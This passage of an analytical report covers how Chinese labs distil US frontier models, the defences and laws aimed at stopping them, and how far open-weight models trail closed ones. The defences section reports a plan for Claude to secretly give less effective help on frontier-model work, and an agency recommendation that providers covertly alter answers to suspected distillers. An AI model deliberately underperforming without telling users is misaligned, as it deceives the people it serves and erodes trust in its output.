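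Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It describes how the use of US models to train Chinese ones has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents.

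GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then. A team trying to copy the frontier would have chosen a newer teacher, so using GPT-4o looks more like a cheap way to produce training data. The documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they don't show how much worse Chinese models would be without it. SCSP, which wants the United States to protect its lead, also accepts that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

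Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' capabilities. He regards it mainly as a substitute for chips. A lab that can't get enough processors can pay by the token to use someone else's, and he thinks getting around a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

#### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Another reason for doubt is that distilled examples mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model did in its successful attempts, so a model that always fails learns nothing from it. DeepSeek allowed 16 attempts at each question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right. If distilled examples raise its success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 56%, which is high enough for reinforcement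 learning to improve the model further.

A strong base model may not need prepared examples to become good at mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which also learned from prepared examples, reached 79.8%. The examples and other extra training added little to R1's mathematics, but they made its answers much easier to read and improved its general conversation.

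R1-Zero may still have learned something from OpenAI indirectly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek denies including such text on purpose. DeepSeek therefore ran another test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have copied its reasoning from o1 because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned itself.

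These results suggest that distillation matters more for small models than for large ones. Qwen 32B scored 25.6 points higher in mathematics with distillation than with reinforcement learning. R1, which was close to the frontier in January 2025, got most of its mathematical ability from reinforcement learning. Washington's claim is therefore more convincing for small, cheap models than for the large ones that compete with Claude and GPT. But this evidence is nearly two years old and mostly concerns mathematics. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at using tools and completing long programming tasks, which may be harder to learn without a teacher.

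#### A substitute for paid experts

An essay in the newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, attributes their use of distillation to a shortage of good training data. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for material from software engineers and other professionals. China has no comparable industry, and one team told the author that the local suppliers it had tried were a waste of time. The essay predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

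The essay also argues that laboratories inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic had accused only independent laboratories. The accusation against Alibaba weakens this part of the argument. If Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, bought more of Claude's answers than the other three laboratories combined.

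### What a follower still has to build

A student that only imitates its teacher can't be expected to lead, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Perfect training would therefore produce a copy. A competitor also can't start copying until the teacher is on sale. If the leader keeps its best model for its own researchers, the copy will be further behind.

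Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments, and Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. One way to achieve this is to train the student only on the teacher's correct solutions. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single try but solved 90% at least once in 64 tries, so its correct solutions could show a student how to solve 90% of them. For the remaining 10%, the student's developer has to find solutions elsewhere or train the model to discover them.

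This requires a strong base model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 80 billion tokens in the cost example are about half a percent of that. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve results in competition mathematics, and it saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32 billion parameters or more.

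Reinforcement learning also needs problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and a lot of compute. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Some could be as long as 65,536 tokens. Lambert notes that generating such answers uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers can't replace them. A follower with access to Claude can spend less on examples, but it still has to pay for the compute its own model uses to generate answers.

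A firm that uses distillation can avoid paying for the base model by starting from someone else's open weights, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama. This works only while Alibaba, Meta or another developer keeps releasing strong open-weight models.

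## Attempts to stop rivals from distilling

To distil a leading model, a firm needs that model's answers, and the laboratory selling them can choose its customers. If leading laboratories could refuse to sell to competitors without driving away other customers, they would keep their lead longer and recover more of their research spending.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

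| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. Anthropic then released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying can therefore start almost as soon as a model is released, and the leader is protected instead by the time a follower needs to train on the answers it has collected.

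Eleven days earlier, in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests aimed at Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

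These companies compete with the firms they accuse. Chinese developers offer free alternatives to paid models, and OpenAI addressed its memo to politicians who can restrict them. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, saying that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and so did not prove that the controls had failed. Anthropic can tell from its logs who asked Claude for what, but not how much the student models improved.

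### The defences and what they cost honest customers

Contract terms are the cheapest defence. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. A company that opens accounts under false names will ignore such a rule, so the rule restricts only the companies that obey it, which lose a cheap way to improve their own models.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its terms through its models' behavior. The documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that Claude would give less effective help with building frontier language models. Users would not be told when this happened, so they could not have known whether a bad answer was deliberate. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that secretly spoils its answers to slow down research its owner dislikes. He later added in *If Claude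 Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) that Anthropic had retreated after widespread outrage among researchers.

Identity checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it says distillers exploited most often. The extra paperwork is also a burden for these customers.

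#### Looking for unusual use

A single request from a distiller can look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A campaign becomes detectable when tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt all target one narrow skill. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks in the larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Each account averaged 27 exchanges a day, which is unremarkable for a software developer. Anthropic therefore has to compare accounts with each other, and it has built classifiers to do so.

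Any such classifier makes mistakes, and honest customers greatly outnumber distillers. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 990 honest customers. A firm that runs the same prompt over every contract in its archive could easily be flagged by mistake.

The harm from wrongly suspecting a customer of distillation depends on how the provider responds. In September 2026 three American security agencies recommended that providers change a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A legitimate customer may not notice the altered answers, and so may not complain as they could if the provider had closed their account.

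#### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Anthropic sends the reasoning to a customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter version, in which the API returns an error if the earlier conversation has been changed. For several models, this check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It applies to all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

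Many legitimate programs change the earlier conversation. They shorten it to save space, insert reminders, or give the model new tools halfway through a job. Their developers can rewrite the software to leave the conversation unchanged, or tell the API to discard the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that discarding it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. If the conversation is left unchanged, the API can reuse stored work, which reduces cost and waiting time. Customers of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything.

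#### Making answers harder to learn from

A laboratory would prefer answers that satisfy customers but teach a student model little. In February Anthropic said it was developing such safeguards but didn't describe them. They are difficult to design because the student learns from the same text the customer reads. A correct program with a clear explanation is both a good answer and a good training example. A laboratory can omit or summarize the reasoning, but it still has to provide the working program the customer is paying for.

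### What the law can reach

American law does not prohibit distillation itself, so a laboratory that wants to sue has to object to how a competitor obtained its model's answers or argue that the competitor broke a prior agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, has said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

Breach of contract is the most direct legal claim, because anyone who opens an account accepts the terms. But the claim works only against those who accepted them, not against a developer who merely downloads an open-weight model trained on Claude's answers. Collecting damages from a company in China would also be hard, and Anthropic had announced no lawsuit by the day after its disclosure, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*.

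Copyright is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because American law protects only works with a human author and a language model wrote the answers. The laboratories also defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use, and a distiller could use the same defence. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and Lichtenberg reports that online commentators mocked the company's complaint about copying.

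Trade-secret law protects only information that is kept secret, and laboratories sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether answers collected on a large scale could qualify. Encrypted reasoning seems more likely to qualify, because the owner has taken steps to hide it. The article, which favours sanctions, suggests that the federal computer-fraud law may fit better than trade-secret law, since the accused laboratories used false credentials to get past access restrictions. Even then, prosecutors could rarely bring defendants in China to court.

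The same article answers the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that authors can sue American laboratories in American courts, whereas nobody can easily sue Chinese ones there. It argues for government action on national security grounds, because the Chinese military could use the copied abilities. That argument doesn't depend on whether American laboratories treated authors fairly, but it gives no reason to restrict distillation by an American or European competitor.

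### Government action in 2026

Congress acted first. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models, and would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to put them on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a company. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

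Critics of the bill say it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a laboratory could widen federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

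In a White House memo the day after the committee vote, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American laboratories and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. He wrote that distilled copies do not match the originals' full abilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. In July he accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, but did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic had published Fable 5's documentation only about six weeks earlier, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Fable's answers could probably have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training.

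On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This claim is stronger than the public evidence supports. Even *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that no outsider has yet shown how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

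By mid-October, none of this had led to sanctions, and the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The April bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October, the sponsors of a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, shared a copy with Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them.

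Sanctions would also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face hard legal questions. Moonshot's Kimi is the most popular of these models among American companies, so freezing Moonshot's assets could disrupt many businesses that have never distilled anything.

Laboratories could defend themselves better by warning each other about suspicious accounts. Just Security reports that they share little because they don't know what antitrust law allows, and it calls for the authorities to issue guidance. Sharing only signs of fraud need not affect prices. But regulators have reason to be careful when the main sellers in such a concentrated market decide together whom to refuse.

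### Whether the defences work

The best evidence that attempts to stop distillation work is a delay at Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the delay, and one blamed it partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

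An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, and its effects are easy to confuse with those of the safeguards against distillation. The rule probably came too late to explain why Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but Reuters' source said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards explain part of a delay of about a month, and the chip rule would explain any further delay. Moonshot's warning that its releases may come half as often also concerns chips.

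This is weak evidence for such a large claim. It comes from one anonymous person, Z.AI did not comment, and a company that is late with a model has an obvious reason to blame somebody else. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous release, and an increase of that size can itself cause delays. The timing does fit the claim, because Anthropic's stricter rules for new accounts apply from 31 August. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes American laboratories and the American government as closing off methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

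Z.AI is still improving its models, however. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times as large because of a new design. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne nine days before the report on Z.AI, found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Both reports can be right if the defences have made distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

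Stopping only some rivals from distilling may not be enough. According to research cited by Just Security, abilities spread inside China after a few laboratories extract them, because those laboratories publish their weights and methods. Others learn from these without opening an account with an American company. To keep an ability out of the open market, the leading firms would have to stop every developer that intends to publish.

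### What blocking protects and what it removes

Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the NIST bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5–10% of what they spend, because it can "distill and steal". He fears that Chinese firms will save their money until the American market falters and then overtake it.

Harrigan gave no source for the 5–10%, and distillation may explain less of it than he thinks. Epoch AI's best guess about efficiency gains implies that a follower twelve months behind needs only 10% of the leader's compute. A follower six months behind needs about a third, so distillation would have to account for much more of its saving. Even if that guess includes some gains from distillation, blocking distillation would not remove all of the follower's saving.

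Whether blocking distillation gives a leader a reason to build its next model depends on how long its lead already lasts. The model in the earlier example cost $1 billion and earns an extra $400 million a month while it is ahead. If better defences lengthen its lead from two months to three, a loss of $200 million becomes a profit of $200 million, and the developer has a reason to build the next model. If they lengthen the lead from four months to five, the profit rises from $600 million to $1 billion, but the model would have been profitable anyway. In both cases, most of the extra $400 million comes from customers, who pay more or wait longer for a cheap alternative. GPT-5's short lead resembles the first case, but no defence against distillation would have stopped Google from overtaking it.

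Blocking distillation would leave competition among the leaders largely intact, since each can pay for its own research. But it would weaken the low-cost followers that, in Goldstein and Salib's argument, hold down prices. The market would probably end up closer to Amodei's three or four firms than to a monopoly or a commodity market.

The terms of service also bind American developers of open-weight models, who could be another source of competition. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that these developers can legally distill Chinese models but not GPT or Claude. Thinking Machines, for example, trained the base of its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi was trained on output from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's abilities could have reached an American competitor through Kimi. Sequoia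 also cites a count in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Sequoia, a venture capital firm, proposes that the leading laboratories sell training rights to verified Western and allied companies. The laboratories could delay access, limit it to certain abilities, charge by use and exclude the most dangerous biological and cyber skills. Start-ups of the kind Sequoia funds would benefit from cheaper access to frontier abilities.

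A leader would grant a licence only at a high price. In the $1 billion example, a licence that let competitors catch up one month sooner would cost the leader $400 million, so the licensees together would have to pay at least that much. Sequoia anticipates that a voluntary market may not develop, and suggests that the government could then make such access a condition of large federal AI contracts.

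## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Published estimates put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers define catching up.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates of the lag count back from a chosen date. A researcher takes the best open-weight model available on that date and finds the last day on which no closed model was better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

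Comparing models released a year apart requires a common scale, because developers soon master old tests and move on to harder ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. As the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch picks the values that best predict all the known results with

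expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. GPT-5 has a capability of 150 on this scale.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best closed models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

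These scores have margins of error of several points, so the estimated lag depends heavily on how near-ties are treated. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months.

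Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 index points for the same period, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the lag.

### The estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later rise to four months may be noise. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

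From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure ought to be close to the other two. It is higher partly because Llama, though open-weight, counts as American, and partly because Epoch ignored only differences of up to one point this time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, so Qwen3-Max had not caught up by this rule, though the two would probably have counted as tied under the resampling method.

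Several groups have measured the lag in cyber skills separately, to learn how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Lyptus Research puts the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

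Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Data up to | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, Epoch's index | 3.5 months |
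| December 2025 | Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | 7 months |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months, or 6 if ties do not count |
| 2026 | Open and closed models, nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | Open and closed models, eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks, AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, Epoch | 7 months |
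| October 2026 | Cyber index, Epoch | 6–7 months |

SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each era halves with every era. In the reasoning era, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Of these two times, only 4.8 months is close to half of 8.5.

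Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the gap measured in each depends on the choice of tests. On several other benchmarks, the original R1 matched o1-preview after only four months. The leaders also kept advancing, and by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7 and had announced Mythos Preview.

### Why the estimates differ

The results in the table differ most between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train their models on public questions, or on tasks that closely resemble them, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. Private tests are biased too, because testers often keep the questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

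Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed the best closed models by a different amount on almost every test. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 found K3 about six weeks behind. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, with a provisional score of 155.5. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own set of tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

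These comparisons exclude models that laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, in June. For an open-weight model that matches Fable 5, measuring from February would add three and a half months to the lag. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so the more recent delay does not mean the true lag is growing.

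A single closed release can widen a gap that had been narrowing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. AISI warned in July that its own estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat that jump. By September, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks without help, GLM-5.3 could too, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Barry's estimate is not far from theirs.

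#### What has changed since May

Epoch's general estimate is now six months old, and closed models have improved quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June. To keep the gap at 8 points, an open-weight model would have needed 166, the score that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached in October.

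That seems unlikely. scaling01 estimated that Z.AI, the fastest-improving of the Chinese laboratories on this index, was gaining about 16 points a year. Adding four months at that pace to Kimi K3's score gives about 161, which would be 13 points behind Fable 5.2. But closed models passed 160 only in the spring or early summer, so the lag in time would still be five to seven months. Customers pay for quality, and the difference in quality can therefore grow while the lag in time stays the same.

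Every estimate of the lag in the table is longer than the two and a half months that the $1 billion model in the earlier example needed to break even. Open-weight models therefore do not usually end a profitable lead, at least for work that needs the best model. Other closed laboratories follow much more closely. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1, according to that month's *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

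### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Many developers of open-weight models have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways to make up for this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. Each helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader:

new gap = old gap × leader's gain ÷ follower's gain

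If a method makes both laboratories twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them does not change. If it makes the follower four times as efficient and the leader only 1.25 times, the gap shrinks to about threefold.

Ho doubts that poorer laboratories have an advantage in inventing better methods, because testing an idea at scale takes compute and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarcity does push poorer laboratories to take risks, and DeepSeek has produced well-known techniques for saving memory and for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI and Google developed most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

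AI researchers clearly copy each other's methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. But the leaders can copy too, and more easily when a follower publishes its weights and methods. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying could replace research.

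Ho thinks training on the leaders' outputs helps followers most. This method comes closest to meeting his condition because a leader gains little by distilling a weaker rival. He doubts that all three methods together make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but he calls his evidence limited.

This is consistent with a follower staying a few months behind without overtaking. It also suggests that the lag depends on the compute gap staying roughly constant, and there are reasons to expect that gap to widen. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The leaders can also use more copies of better models for their own research. Even Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

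### Who pays for open weights

The lag also depends on which companies publish their weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* in July 2024, but on 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, a level that closed models had first passed on 5 February. If Meta had released the weights, open models would have been about two months behind. Instead, Kimi K2.6 became the leading open model twelve days later, five months behind the closed models. Meta has said it plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

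Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and in April 2026 Epoch saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed. Baidu, the Chinese search company, became more open after DeepSeek published R1, and released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model.

OpenAI releases open-weight models and sells closed ones. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, and two days later it began selling GPT-5, which scored 150. A company loses few customers by releasing a weaker model like this, because anyone who needs the best model still has to pay for it. Such a release also does little to shorten open models' lag behind the best closed ones.

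Kimi K3 is the main evidence that open releases are not declining. It was the largest open-weight model yet when it was released, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. Meta funds its research with advertising, and Alibaba charges for running Qwen on its cloud. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, has no such parent business, so its investors and the customers of its own service have to cover the cost of a model that other companies can also host.

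#### When openness pays

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when a developer gains from being open. They assume that a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, from good documentation to downloadable weights. A customer then builds an application on the developer's model. Later a rival offers a model at a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

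Openness makes the application cheaper to build, so the customer uses the model more and pays more in fees. But it also teaches the customer things that make the rival's model easier to adopt. What keeps the customer is experience with the first model. If u is the amount of use before the rival arrives, k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of staying, and o is openness, the customer stays when

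k × u ≥ o

The developer has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. In Defend, it also charges a high fee but limits openness enough to keep the customer. In Dominate, it charges a low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and stays even though the developer is fairly open. The table shows the developer's total profit in one of the paper's numerical examples, where openness runs from 0 to 1.5.

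| Value of experience, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

Openness falls and then rises as experience with a model becomes more valuable. A developer that can't keep its customers loses nothing by being open, and one with very loyal customers can be open and still keep them. A developer in between has the most reason to close its models. If agents and coding tools make experience with one model more valuable than in the chatbot era, some developers would move from the first row to the second, and Meta's and Alibaba's recent choices would look like Defend. Xu and colleagues caution that other causes, such as differences in capability, can produce the same pattern.

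Their model also assumes that the two developers' models are about equally good and that a developer sets the price of using its own model. Neither assumption fits downloadable weights well. Anyone can host Kimi and undercut Moonshot, so Moonshot cannot charge a Harvest fee for long. A follower may publish its weights for the simpler reason that few customers would try a slightly worse closed model from an unfamiliar company.

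### What the November chip rule may do

Chinese developers have got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, renting large amounts of this computing power has required an American licence. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models.

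Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if each new open-weight model is as close to the frontier as the last one was. Suppose every open-weight model is five months behind on its release day. If the next one comes out six months later, the lag grows from five months to 11 in the meantime and averages eight. If the next one comes out 12 months later, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

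This effect would be smaller if several laboratories took turns releasing models. With four of them releasing at even intervals, a better model arrives every six weeks, and the average lag is 5.75 months. If all four took twice as long between releases, the average lag would rise only to 6.5 months. The larger danger for these laboratories is that models trained with less compute would be further behind at release.

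Chinese developers may find ways to use less computing power, and the new design that Z.AI credits for GLM-5.4's performance may be one of them. The Moonshot forecast also depends on whether the government grants licences and whether companies find other suppliers. Data centres in Asia have started approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, so the leaders could gain some of the capacity that the followers lose.

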